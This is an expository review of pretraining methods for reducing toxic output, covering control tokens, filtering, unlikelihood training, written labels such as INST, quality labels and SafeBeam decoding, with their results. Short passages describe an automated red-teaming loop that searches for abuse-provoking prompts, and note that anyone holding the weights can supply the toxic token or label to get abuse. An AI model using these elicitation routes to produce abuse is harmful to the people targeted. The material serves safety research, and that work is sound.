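In tagging, the text corresponds to the actions in a Decision Transformer, and the control token corresponds to the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Stitching means combining the good parts of different mediocre records into one good performance, which is hard when each record's only label is a poor total. A toxic tag on a whole document creates the same problem, which may be part of why sentence tags worked better for Korbak and colleagues.

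Researchers have since tried richer signals than the return. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists models conditioned on future states or on example records of the task, and concludes that the choice of signal is central to how well such models generalise. A toxicity token with two values carries much less information than these signals.

### Writing with the clean token

To generate text, the developer puts the clean token at the start, where the user doesn't see it. Korbak and colleagues placed it directly after the marker that opens a new document. Anyone who has the model's weights can put the toxic token there instead.

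A model that has learned to predict control tokens will also tend to generate them. At the end of a sentence, it might give the clean token a probability of 95%, the toxic token 4% and ordinary words 1%. If it picked the toxic token, the next sentence would probably be abusive. The developer can prevent this by setting the toxic token's probability to zero at every step and scaling up the other probabilities.

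When testing for toxicity, Korbak and colleagues blocked the model from generating either token. In the example, the 1% probability of ordinary words then becomes 100%. The model therefore generates its second sentence without a token in front of it, which was rare in the training data. Leaving 1% of the training sentences untagged presumably helped the model handle such cases.

For computer code, the researchers tagged each line by whether it followed a style guide. During generation, they blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a new good token before each line. They deleted these tokens afterwards. This method repeats the instruction throughout the text, so it may work better for long output.

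Even with the toxic token blocked, the model can still write an insult after the clean token, especially if the prompt is already abusive. Korbak and colleagues tested such prompts by putting the clean token before the prompt and blocking the toxic token in the reply. The abusive prompt then contradicts the clean token. In the training data, abuse followed a clean token mainly where the classifier had missed it, and such text often stays abusive.

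The token still had a large effect. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoke abuse from the tagged model and from one trained without tags. Replies to the worst prompt it found for each model had an average toxicity score of 0.16 for the tagged model and 0.96 for the untagged one.

With sentence tags, the developer could also put a new clean token between the prompt and the reply. This arrangement is familiar from training, where many clean sentences follow abusive ones, like the one about the ferry in the Mill Street post. It works only if the prompt ends with a complete sentence. The prompts in Gehman and colleagues' test stop mid-sentence, where sentence-tagged training data never has a control token.

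## Control tokens tested against filtering and other training objectives

Besides turning a toxicity score into a control token, a developer can use it to decide which documents to delete, how much a sentence counts in the loss, or which sentences the model should learn to avoid. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four such methods and with standard pretraining, using the same corpus, classifier and model size for each.

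### How each method uses the scores

The researchers trained six models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of compute at that size. The text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public mix of web pages, books, papers and code. The researchers also ran the same comparison for personal data, such as email addresses, and for Python code that breaks a style guide.

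Korbak and colleagues wrote on the forum LessWrong that they set the Detoxify threshold for conditional training so low that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token. The other 95%, most of them harmless, received the bad token.

To filter the data, the researchers averaged the sentence scores in each document, discarded documents with an average above 0.00078, and trained on the rest with the standard loss. They report that this left the best 25% of documents, which the model read about four times to reach 3.32 billion tokens.

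Unlikelihood training uses the standard loss on clean sentences, but on toxic ones it trains the model to make each token less likely:

unlikelihood loss = −Σ(clean) log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) − α Σ(toxic) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

The factor α, which was 1 for toxicity, controls how much the toxic sentences count. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5 after "Whoever planned this is a brainless", the loss for that token is 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.02, so does the loss. But the same term applies to every other word in the sentence. A model that gives "is" a probability of 0.9 after "Whoever planned this" has a loss of 2.3, even though the prediction is good. The cutoff was again 0.00078, so training also penalized the model for predicting ordinary words in a great many harmless sentences.

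Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's standard loss by a weight that shrinks as its toxicity score *s* rises:

weight = exp(−*s* / β)

With β set to 1, the value used for toxicity, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0 has a weight of 1 and a sentence with a score of 1 has a weight of 0.37, so even the most toxic sentences still count in training.

Advantage-weighted regression instead weights a sentence by how much cleaner it is than the model expected. An extra output of the model estimates the reward, which is minus the toxicity score, and the loss trains this estimate *V* along with the predictions:

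advantage-weighted loss = −α Σ exp((−*s* − *V*) / β) log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) + (1 − α) Σ (*V* + *s*)²

If the model predicts a toxicity score of 0.6 for a sentence in the middle of an abusive thread and the sentence scores 0.1, it gets a weight of 1.65. Here α was 0.5 and β was 1.

### How toxic the samples were

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model without a prompt and averaged their Detoxify scores. The standard model averaged 0.0141 and the conditional model 0.0011, about 13 times lower. If a harmless sample scores 0.0005 and an abusive one 0.9, these averages correspond to abuse in about 1.5% and 0.07% of samples. Measures of the most toxic samples also improved about tenfold, so the reduction was not limited to mildly rude text.

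Filtering came second, and unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity considerably. The two weighted methods improved only slightly on standard training, which is unsurprising for reward-weighted regression because it still gives abusive text a lot of weight. Toxicity kept falling throughout both conditional training and filtering and showed no clear sign of levelling off, so more data might have lowered it further.

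All of the conditional model's samples started with the good token, so 0.0011 does not apply to text it generates without that token. The researchers also used sampling settings that favour likely words and cut off unlikely ones. Without these settings, both models would probably write more abuse, and the ratio between them could differ.

Another reason for caution is that Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the samples. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a detoxification paper, also tested a filter built on the classifier used for evaluation, and called this the best case for the defender. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, all five methods had this advantage over standard training, so it should affect their ranking less than it affects the thirteenfold gap. It could still favour conditional training, because the good token marks the sentences that Detoxify scores as least toxic. The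 researchers did not ask people to rate the samples, and Quark's gain had looked smaller in human ratings.

Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training is less likely to exploit a classifier's mistakes than methods that maximise its score. The model learns to imitate the safest part of web text, and nothing in the loss rewards it for scoring better than the cutoff. This seems right, but the model can still imitate the classifier's mistakes, including its tendency to overrate the toxicity of harmless text about minorities.

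### What happened to general ability

As their main measure of ability, the researchers estimated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They took 4,096 samples of GPT-3's writing, each up to 64 tokens long, and compared the probabilities that GPT-3 and the small model gave to each one:

divergence = average of log [*p*(sample | GPT-3) / *p*(sample | small model)]

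If GPT-3 gives a sample a probability of one in a million and the small model gives it one in 20 million, the sample counts as log 20, or about 3, in the average. A lower average means that the small model gives GPT-3's samples a higher probability.

The researchers acknowledge that this measure favours models trained with the standard loss, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 that way. GPT-3's samples presumably include some abuse, and a model that has learned to avoid abuse looks worse because it assigns that text a low probability. The bias counts against all five methods, especially those that avoid abuse most successfully.

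In the toxicity experiment, conditional training nevertheless had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five methods. For personal data and code, it was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. It was the only method on the frontier in all three experiments.

The researchers put the good token before GPT-3's samples when they measured the conditional model's divergence. Only about 5% of training sentences had that token, or around 170 million tokens of text if they were of average length. A model trained on so little text would be very weak, so the conditional model must have learned most of its ability from sentences with the bad token. This is good evidence that what a model learns from sentences with one token carries over to the other, which tagging depends on. But nearly all the sentences with the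 bad token were harmless, so it doesn't show that the model gained anything from the abusive ones.

Results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, match the divergence figures. The conditional model was slightly more accurate than the standard one, while the other four methods lowered accuracy. The drop was especially large for unlikelihood training, probably because it penalised many correct predictions of ordinary words.

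The researchers also fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes judging sentiment and grammar. The table shows the average scores for the toxicity and personal-data models, along with the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes between weight updates.

| Method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | Batch size, personal data | GLUE, personal data |
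|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

An untrained model of the same size scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had apparently learned very little. The batch size is a more likely cause than the weights. With 1,024 sequences per batch, the model gets a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text as it would with 64. The researchers chose batch sizes by training loss, separately for each method, and the two weighted methods did much better on personal data, where they used batches of 64. The weights can hardly be the cause, because most sentences have toxicity scores near zero and therefore weights near 1, which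 makes this method almost the same as standard pretraining. The two methods' poor results on toxicity are therefore weak evidence about weighting as an approach.

Conditional training and filtering were practically tied, with averages of 71.4 and 71.0, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The filtered model scored higher on five of the eight tasks, and the conditional model's lead comes largely from a grammar test, where it scored 33.4 to the filtered model's 29.9.

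None of these tests measures whether a model can recognise abuse. This is a serious gap, since Longpre and colleagues later found that filtering hurt that skill. Korbak and colleagues argue that the conditional model learns useful representations from the whole corpus, including undesirable text. GLUE is at most an indirect test of this claim, and the filtered model did almost as well on it as the conditional model.

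The good token also made the conditional model's samples less varied. Word choice across 2,048 samples had lower entropy, meaning the model relied more on common words. Filtering had a similar but weaker effect. Within a single sample, the conditional model repeated itself about as much as the standard model did. Unlikelihood training and the two weighted methods produced normal variety overall but slightly more repetition within samples. Korbak and colleagues regard some loss of variety as unavoidable because the model is imitating only part of the web.

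### Adversarial prompts

Samples without a prompt don't show how a model responds to someone who is trying to provoke it. The researchers therefore started with a pool of prompts from the hardest part of Gehman and colleagues' test and repeated three steps for ten rounds:

1. The model under attack writes 512 replies to each new prompt. The prompt's score is the average toxicity of the replies.
2. The procedure picks four prompts at random, strongly favouring high scores. A prompt scoring 0.5 is about 55 times as likely to come up as one scoring 0.1.
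3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, reads the four prompts as examples and makes 20 attempts at writing more like them. These join the pool.

They ran the whole procedure ten times for each model. Conditional training and filtering both held up well. The conditional model's pool had an average score as low as a tenth of the standard model's. Even after ten rounds, its score was much lower than the standard model's after one.

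Unlikelihood training resisted adversarial prompts best, by a wide margin. The most effective prompt that InstructGPT found against it had an average score of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. That prompt was the single letter "B", which suggests that the search found nothing that worked. The model was also unusually robust on a fixed set of hard prompts, so its success doesn't depend on using InstructGPT as the attacker.

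This difference makes sense because an abusive prompt works against the good token, whereas unlikelihood training lowers the probability of abusive words whatever comes before them. Some of the robustness from unlikelihood training may also be a side effect of damage to the model. The model's poor LAMBADA result suggests that it makes little use of the preceding text, which would also make abusive prompts less effective. Even so, the difference in robustness counts against control tokens for a developer worried only about hostile users.

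The pool's average score was still rising in the tenth round for every method, so a more persistent attacker would probably get worse replies than the researchers recorded.

In the personal-data experiment, conditional training again lowered the average score of the pool, but the worst single prompt drew 0.058 items of personal data per character from the conditional model, compared with 0.036 from the standard one. The prompt was a list of five email addresses, which the model presumably continued. A better average evidently doesn't guarantee a better worst case, although conditional training improved both on toxicity.

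### How fair the comparison with filtering is

Korbak and colleagues' filter was very strict. If it kept a quarter of the documents, it was about as severe as Welbl and colleagues' harshest filter, which kept 22% and did a lot of damage. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text about dangerous biology, removed only 8.42% of pretraining documents with its strong filter, so its filtered models needed only slightly more than one pass over the remaining text. Korbak and colleagues' filtered model may have lost ability because it trained on the same small corpus several times. A looser filter would have avoided that repetition.

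But the researchers chose this cutoff after trying several and weighing toxicity against divergence from GPT-3, as they did for the control tokens. A looser filter would have let more abuse through. How much text the filter kept is uncertain. The documentation for the released code, copied in ecosyste.ms' *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), labels the filtered models "Filtering median". This suggests that the filter kept half of the documents, in which case the model trained on each one only twice.

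The good token was stricter still. An equally strict filter would keep about 5% of the text, and the model would have to read it 20 times. Tagging made this cutoff feasible because the model could still learn from the other 95%. This practical advantage could account for much of conditional training's lead, but it differs from the benefit of learning something useful from abuse, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Training a third model with the same tokens on the same corpus, minus the small share of sentences that really are abusive, could have separated them.

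The tokens also had the advantage of marking single sentences, whereas the filter discarded whole documents, including their harmless sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing individual tokens suppressed an unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents did, and harmed other abilities less. That paper filtered medical text, but a finer filter might also narrow the gap between filtering and control tokens for toxicity.

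Conditional training isn't always better than filtering. In the code experiment, filtering produced fewer style violations than conditional training. It was also the only method to match standard pretraining on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

It is also unclear whether the ranking holds for larger models. When asked about models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure, but they regarded the steady improvement with more data as weak evidence that the method would also improve with model size. They also point to PaLM 2, a much larger Google model from 2023, whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues later tested harm tags in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Filtering may also benefit from scale, since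 *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that it became more effective as models grew.

### Adding the tokens late

Adding control tokens to a model near the end of its training would take much less compute than retraining from scratch. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues took copies of the standard model after 50% and 90% of its training and switched to each of the five methods for the rest. They compared the results with the model that had control tokens from the beginning.

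On toxicity, the model trained with tokens throughout did clearly better than every model that switched late, and switching at 90% was worse than switching at 50%. The personal-data experiment showed the same pattern, with an average score of 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with the best late method after a switch at 50%, and 0.0023 after a switch at 90%. Under attack, training with tokens throughout always beat using them for only the last 10% of training, and usually beat using them for the last 50%.

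These tests used more late training than is usual. The researchers note that two well-known fine-tuning projects used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining budget, far less than 10%.

They propose the Fresh Start Hypothesis to explain the gap, which holds that it is easier to learn good behaviour than to unlearn bad behaviour. They admit that the evidence for it is not strong. Language models tend to retain their training data, and larger ones retain it better, which would make late correction harder as models grow. But that finding comes from models learning new tasks, and retention may be weaker when training pushes a model to change its behaviour.

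A simpler explanation is that the late models trained on less tagged text. The full model trained on 3.32 billion tokens of it, the model that switched at 50% trained on half as many, and the one that switched at 90% trained on a tenth. Toxicity kept falling as conditional training went on, so this difference alone would produce a gap. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour depends closely on how much feedback it gets during training. After a switch at 90%, the setback from adding new control tokens also lasted for almost a third of the remaining training.

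The comparison also leaves out the strongest methods applied late in training, such as Quark. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to make an already trained model safer, but dropped it because their results were not competitive with simpler fine-tuning. They expected that a usable assistant would still need reinforcement learning from human feedback, and suggested that conditional training could reduce the amount needed.

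The advice to start as early as possible may not always hold. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data sources and interventions fixed and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard decoding, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models, especially after benign fine-tuning. Starting at 0% worked better when the decoding method steered the model towards safe text.

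The two results conflict only in part, because the models that started late had read different text beforehand. Sam and colleagues' models had read only safe text, whereas Korbak and colleagues' had learned from untagged abuse. Both results are compatible with the idea that a model should not read abuse without a label. They differ on whether it needs to read labelled abuse from the beginning, and in Sam and colleagues' experiment, that depends on how the developer plans to generate text.

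## Toxicity labels written in ordinary words

A control token is a new item in the vocabulary, so the model must learn its meaning from the tagged text alone. A developer can instead write the label in ordinary words, such as "This is a toxic post". A written label leaves the vocabulary unchanged, and the model may benefit from what it learns about those words elsewhere in the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested two kinds of written label in models trained from scratch.

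### MEDA and INST

MEDA, short for meta-data augmentation, puts a toxicity score in front of the text. INST, short for instruction augmentation, puts a sentence there. If the post about the Mill Street bridge scored 0.5 or more, the model might read one of these:

| Method | What the model reads in training |
|---|---|
| MEDA | toxicity: 0.5 The Mill Street bridge reopens on Monday after nine months of repairs. Whoever planned this is a brainless idiot. Take the ferry until then. |
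| INST | This is a toxic post. Post: The Mill Street bridge reopens on Monday after nine months of repairs. Whoever planned this is a brainless idiot. Take the ferry until then. |

For INST, the researchers pick the wording at random from a short list. Some wordings describe the text, while others are instructions for producing it, such as "Complete the following text in a respectable manner". The number in a MEDA label only names a category, so a chunk that scores 0.8 gets "toxicity: 0.5", and one that scores 0.02 gets "toxicity: 0.1".

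Both methods label 90% of the toxic chunks, but INST also labels 90% of the clean ones, while MEDA labels only 50%. This leaves about 65% of chunks unmodified under INST and 79% under MEDA. Training seems to require some unlabelled text for the model to work without a label. When Gao and colleagues put a web address before every training document, their model averaged 50.3% on ten tests that left the address out, compared with 55.7% for a standard model. Using documents without addresses for the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7%.

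Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models of two sizes, 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on two amounts of data, 96 million and 150 million chunks (roughly 190 and 300 billion tokens). For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model, a MEDA model, an INST model and a filtered model. Both amounts of data are far larger than the 3.32 billion tokens in Korbak and colleagues' experiment.

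The filter replaced toxic chunks with cleaner ones, so all the models trained on the same number of chunks. This makes it a fairer baseline than Korbak and colleagues' filter. It is also mild, since it replaced only 4.14% of the corpus.

### With and without the label

The researchers tested the models on Gehman and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, once without a label and once with the clean label in front of each prompt. The table shows the change relative to the standard model, averaged over the four configurations.

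| Method | Toxicity probability, no label | Toxicity probability, clean label | Expected maximum toxicity, no label | Expected maximum toxicity, clean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −17% | – | −8% | – |
| MEDA | −11% | −54% | −5% | −26% |
| INST | −8% | −61% | −3% | −29% |

Leaving out the label made the reduction 54 percentage points smaller for INST and 43 points smaller for MEDA. In all four configurations, the filtered model was less toxic than either tagged model without its label. One likely reason is that 94% of the unlabelled chunks under INST score between 0.1 and 0.5, so the model was trained on little very clean text without a label.

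The widely quoted 61% therefore applies only if the developer puts the clean label in front of every prompt. INST beat the strictest filter in the study, which had a threshold of 0.35, when the label was used, but did much worse than that filter without it.

INST seems to work better in larger models. The researchers also trained models with 8.3 billion parameters on 150 million chunks, which allows a comparison across three sizes:

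| Parameters | Filtering | INST, no label | INST, clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | −16.0% | −5.4% | −59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −16.5% | −9.2% | −63.5% |
| 8.3 billion | −19.6% | −13.4% | −69.5% |

These figures are again reductions in toxicity probability. Even without the label, INST improved faster than filtering as model size increased, though filtering was still ahead at the largest size. Each figure comes from one training run, so extending the trend to much larger models would be risky.

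The test is also easy for a label at the start of the text, because each continuation is at most 20 tokens long and comes shortly after the label. The results therefore don't show whether the effect would last through a long answer. Prabhumoye and colleagues also pooled toxic and non-toxic prompts, which hides how well the label works when the prompt is already toxic.

They acknowledge that someone could use the toxic label to make the model write abuse, but they did not measure how much abuse it would write. Writing the label in ordinary words makes this misuse easier, because an online service can block a special token in a user's message but can hardly block every phrase that means "this is a toxic post".

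### Whether the wording matters

Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that instructions reduce toxicity more than metadata does. However, in their main comparison, INST gave the clean label to nearly twice as many chunks as MEDA. They also varied the share of chunks given the clean label in 357-million-parameter models trained on 96 million chunks, which allows a fair comparison of the two wordings. The table shows toxicity probability with the clean label, compared with 0.36 for the standard model.

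| Share of chunks with the clean label | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 17.3% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 31.1% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

When the same share of clean text is labelled, "toxicity: 0.1" works about as well as a full sentence, and neither wording is consistently better. Most of INST's apparent advantage comes from labelling more clean text. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that meaningless strings were as useful as real web addresses.

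The researchers never tested the standard model with the clean label, an important control because the model had presumably read words like "non-toxic" in training and might have responded to them. Other experiments provide conflicting evidence about what would have happened. *RSA-Control* (2024) reports that prompting GPT-2 with "the text is non-toxic:" made its output *more* toxic, probably because people tend to write such phrases before text that others could take as offensive. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia's address made even a standard model's output less toxic, though the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses.

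Prompting alone is unlikely to explain INST's results. Every INST model received the same label in its prompt, but the label worked much better when more of the training text carried it. The control would still have helped estimate how much of the 61% depends on tagged training.

### General ability and the detection of bias

The researchers tested general ability on five benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. Average accuracy under MEDA, INST and filtering stayed close to the standard model's, and the largest drop for INST was 1.3% in relative terms. Even the filter with a threshold of 0.35 left average accuracy slightly above the standard model's. The corpus had plenty of clean text to replace what the filters removed, so keeping the toxic chunks showed no advantage on these benchmarks.

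The researchers ran all five benchmarks without the label, which affects their comparison with DExperts, a method that steers a finished model's choice of words using two additional models. DExperts reduced toxicity probability by 69.5%, slightly more than INST's 63.5% in a model of similar size, but it lowered benchmark accuracy by 15%. INST's toxicity was measured with the label and its accuracy without it, so a developer who always supplies the label would also need accuracy measured with the label.

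The only test of ability that used the label was E2E, in which the model turns a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. Adding the label changed the score very little, with an average gain of 2.0% for INST. This is some evidence that the label doesn't harm short factual writing, but a model is unlikely to write abusive text when describing a restaurant, even without the label.

Prabhumoye and colleagues hoped that labelled toxic text would also help a model recognise abuse. They showed each model 32 solved examples from Social Bias Frames and then asked it to judge new posts. The four tasks were to decide whether a post is offensive, intentionally insulting, or lewd, and whether it targets a group or an individual. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for a model that guesses.

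INST raised the average AUC by a relative 1.3%, from 51.9 to 52.5, but the filtered models did better, with 53.1. All of these models were close to guessing. Changing only the share of clean labels under MEDA moved a small model's AUC between 47.6 and 52.6, so the differences between methods are probably noise.

The result is clearer for the 8.3-billion-parameter models. The standard model scored 54.7, the INST model 61.7 and the filtered model 61.0. Labelling the toxic text and replacing it with clean text therefore helped almost equally, which is not what the researchers hoped for. It is hard to see why a model would need to read labelled abuse to recognise it when the filtered model did about as well without seeing those chunks.

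In one contrary result, a 357-million-parameter model's bias detection fell by 8% when the researchers removed toxic documents without replacing them. But the drop is only about four points, on a measure that moves by that much for no obvious reason. It is weaker evidence than Longpre and colleagues' results, which came from models that could identify toxic text well.

### Quality labels and written critiques

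Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, apply written labels to a different problem. They come mostly from NVIDIA, and Prabhumoye is one of them. Their aim is to make models better at tasks such as mathematics and programming for the same amount of compute. The method, IXT for short, works as follows:

1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model, reads each document and scores its writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency from 1 to 5.
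2. It then gives an overall score and writes a critique of one or two sentences.
3. The developer puts a label for the overall score, from "[low]" to "[high]", in front of the document, or uses the full critique instead.
4. The new model trains on the label and the document together, and the loss covers both.
5. At generation, the developer supplies a label or a critique that describes the desired output, such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise."

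The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on Dolmino, a curated mix of text, and labelled only a subset of mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

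They also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model from two points, after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. At 12 trillion, further training on code brought its HumanEval score to 65.8 with labels and 55.2 without. At 18 trillion, labels improved HumanEval by 10.3 points but lowered the score on MBPP, another programming test, by 4.7. Further mathematics training at that stage lowered the model's GSM8K score from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them.

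Cui and colleagues gave the standard model the same labels and critiques, a control that the INST study lacked. In an experiment that continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on Dolmino, the standard model averaged 46.8 in the comparison with quality labels. It averaged 49.6 with critiques in the prompt, while the model trained on critiques averaged 55.7. On these figures, adding critiques to the prompt accounts for almost a third of the 8.9-point improvement, and the rest depends on training with them.

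IXT also depends heavily on someone supplying the label. When tested without a label, the IXT model performed about as well as the standard model. INST had the same weakness but kept a small part of its benefit.

Quality labels may not be generally useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label and found that only web addresses sped up training. Quality scores had no clear benefit. Topic and format labels didn't speed up training either, but they were effective for steering the output. Fan and colleagues left the labels out of the loss, while Cui and colleagues included them, but this difference may not explain why their results disagree.

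Cui and colleagues tested for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, but not for toxic output or responses to harmful requests. None of the five scores measures harm either. A fluent and well-informed extremist essay could be labelled "[high]", so asking the model for high quality would not necessarily keep abuse out of its writing.

The researchers note that a developer could use a more targeted rubric. A critique of the Mill Street post could identify the travel news as useful and the second sentence as an insult, which is far more informative than labeling the whole post toxic. The moral reflections that Minder and colleagues added to their corpus are closer to this idea. They annotated every document their classifier rated harmful, along with an equal amount of harmless text, which came to about 10% of all documents. Because harmless documents have reflections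 too, the presence of a reflection reveals little about a document, and the model has to use the reflection's content.

### Use in released models

Google used toxicity tags in a released model, PaLM 2, though as control tokens rather than ordinary words. *Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) reviews what Google published about the training data and reports that Google used Perspective to identify toxic text, but did not disclose the threshold or whether it scored sentences, documents or something else. Google also gave no details about removing toxic text and too few about the control tokens to reproduce the method. This makes it difficult to judge how much the tags contributed to PaLM 2's results or to compare them with INST.

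Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the published information on five other models or model families, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude, and their summaries mention no toxicity tags. Meta appears to have put off dealing with toxicity in Llama 2 until a later stage of training. They found almost no public information about Claude's pretraining data.

A limited search turned up no documented toxicity tags in models from 2025 and 2026. The descriptions of training data that it did find concentrate on other things:

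- *Olmo 3* (2025) covers removing duplicates, choosing the mix of sources and repeating high-quality text.
- *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it rephrased web pages.
- *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists three filters added to existing datasets, which select educational pages, suitably licensed code files and documents that aren't empty.

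Companies that publish little about their data could be using tags without saying so.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on open training data, also proposes written warnings. A language model would write one for each toxic text and rewrite the most extreme texts. The warning should be in the language of the text, because English warnings on French or German documents would teach the model being trained to associate content moderation with English. If the language model finds that a flagged text is harmless, it would explain this in the warning, which could help correct the classifier's false alarms.

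It is unclear whether any released model has trained on these warnings. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large open collection of training text, reports using the same project's toxicity classifier to filter out harmful content before release.

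## Tags the model learns to predict, and decoding that avoids them

A control token or a written label steers a model only if someone supplies it. Maini and colleagues instead scatter a tag through harmful passages and train the model to predict it like any other token. At every point in a text, the trained model then gives a probability that a harm tag comes next. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability to avoid harmful continuations, so the prompt doesn't need a tag.

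### What scattered tags teach the model

The harm tag is a special token that stands for "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues insert it at random positions in every passage their classifiers rated unsafe, and never in safe text. The number of tags is 5% of the passage's length. If the classifiers rated the Mill Street post unsafe, its 24 words would get about one tag, which could land beside the insult or in the news about the ferry.

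The loss is the same as in standard pretraining. Sam and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, describe the tag as ordinary text that the model predicts. To predict it well, the model has to work out whether it is reading a harmful passage:

probability that a tag comes next ≈ 5% × probability that the passage is harmful

The tag probability therefore reaches its maximum of about 5% only when the passage is certain to be harmful. A tag probability of 4% corresponds to an 80% chance of harm. "Harmful" here means flagged by the classifiers, and judging by Minder and colleagues' audit, the flagged text probably includes a good deal of spam and source code.

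Random placement makes the training signal less precise. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Safe Data* that a tag may come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. The model can also learn a shortcut. Safe text never contains a tag, so a single tag shows that the whole passage is harmful. The first tag comes after about 20 tokens on average, and from then on the model can predict further tags without judging the content.

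The reverse inference, from missing tags to safe text, causes trouble during generation. A harmful passage has only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing no tag in its first 60 tokens, so a long text without tags looks safe. Suppose the wording alone suggests an 80% chance of harm. After 60 untagged tokens, a model that had learned these statistics perfectly would lower that chance to 16%, and the tag probability would drop from 4% to 0.8%. Generated text normally contains no tags, so the tag probability should become a weaker warning of harm as an answer gets longer. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and a real model may not track missing tags so closely.

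To judge whether exposure to harmful text is useful, we need to know whether the tagged passages are the original text or a cleaned-up version. Maini and colleagues appear to tag the original, since they describe tagging each segment they scored as unsafe in the raw data. Sam and colleagues also refer to annotated unsafe data. However, the data mixes in the ablations consist of the safest web text plus rewritten or synthetic replacements for the rest, which leaves no raw harmful text to tag. Maini and colleagues presumably put the raw passages back for the tagged model, but they do not report how much they added.

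### How SafeBeam works

SafeBeam modifies beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several unfinished versions, called beams, and extends them in parallel. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends each beam with several of the likeliest next tokens, which produces a larger set of candidates.
2. For each candidate, it adds the log-probability of the new token to the total for the text so far.
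3. It runs the model one token ahead on each candidate and records the probability of the harm tag.
4. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. From the remaining half, it keeps the likeliest candidates as the beams for the next step.

At the end, it returns the likeliest of the remaining texts. Ordinary beam search skips steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the text so far is "Whoever planned this is a", and the developer keeps only one beam. The numbers in this example are invented:

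| Next word | Probability of the word | Tag probability | Implied chance of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brainless | 30% | 4.0% | 80% | Dropped |
| complete | 25% | 2.5% | 50% | Dropped |
| genius | 10% | 0.6% | 12% | Chosen |
| civil | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | Survives the cut, but is less likely than "genius" |

Ordinary beam search would choose "brainless", but SafeBeam chooses "genius", even though the model never gave the harm tag more than a 4% chance. SafeBeam uses only the order of the tag probabilities, so they don't need to be high. The signal also fades, but this matters little because all the candidates at a given step are equally long, and the missing tags lower their tag probabilities without changing the order.

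This rule always drops half the candidates, even when all of them are harmless. If the text so far is "Take the ferry until", the four candidates might have tag probabilities of 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Even 0.04% corresponds to less than a 1% chance of harm, and the differences are probably noise. SafeBeam still drops two candidates, possibly including the best one.

The opposite case is more serious. In the middle of an abusive rant, the tag probabilities might be 4.8%, 4.7%, 4.5% and 4.4%. Every candidate is at least 88% likely to be harmful, but SafeBeam still keeps two and continues. At the start of a reply, a safety-trained model will usually have a refusal among its candidates, so dropping the more harmful ones can steer it toward refusing. After several harmful words, the beams may all be variations on the same harmful answer.

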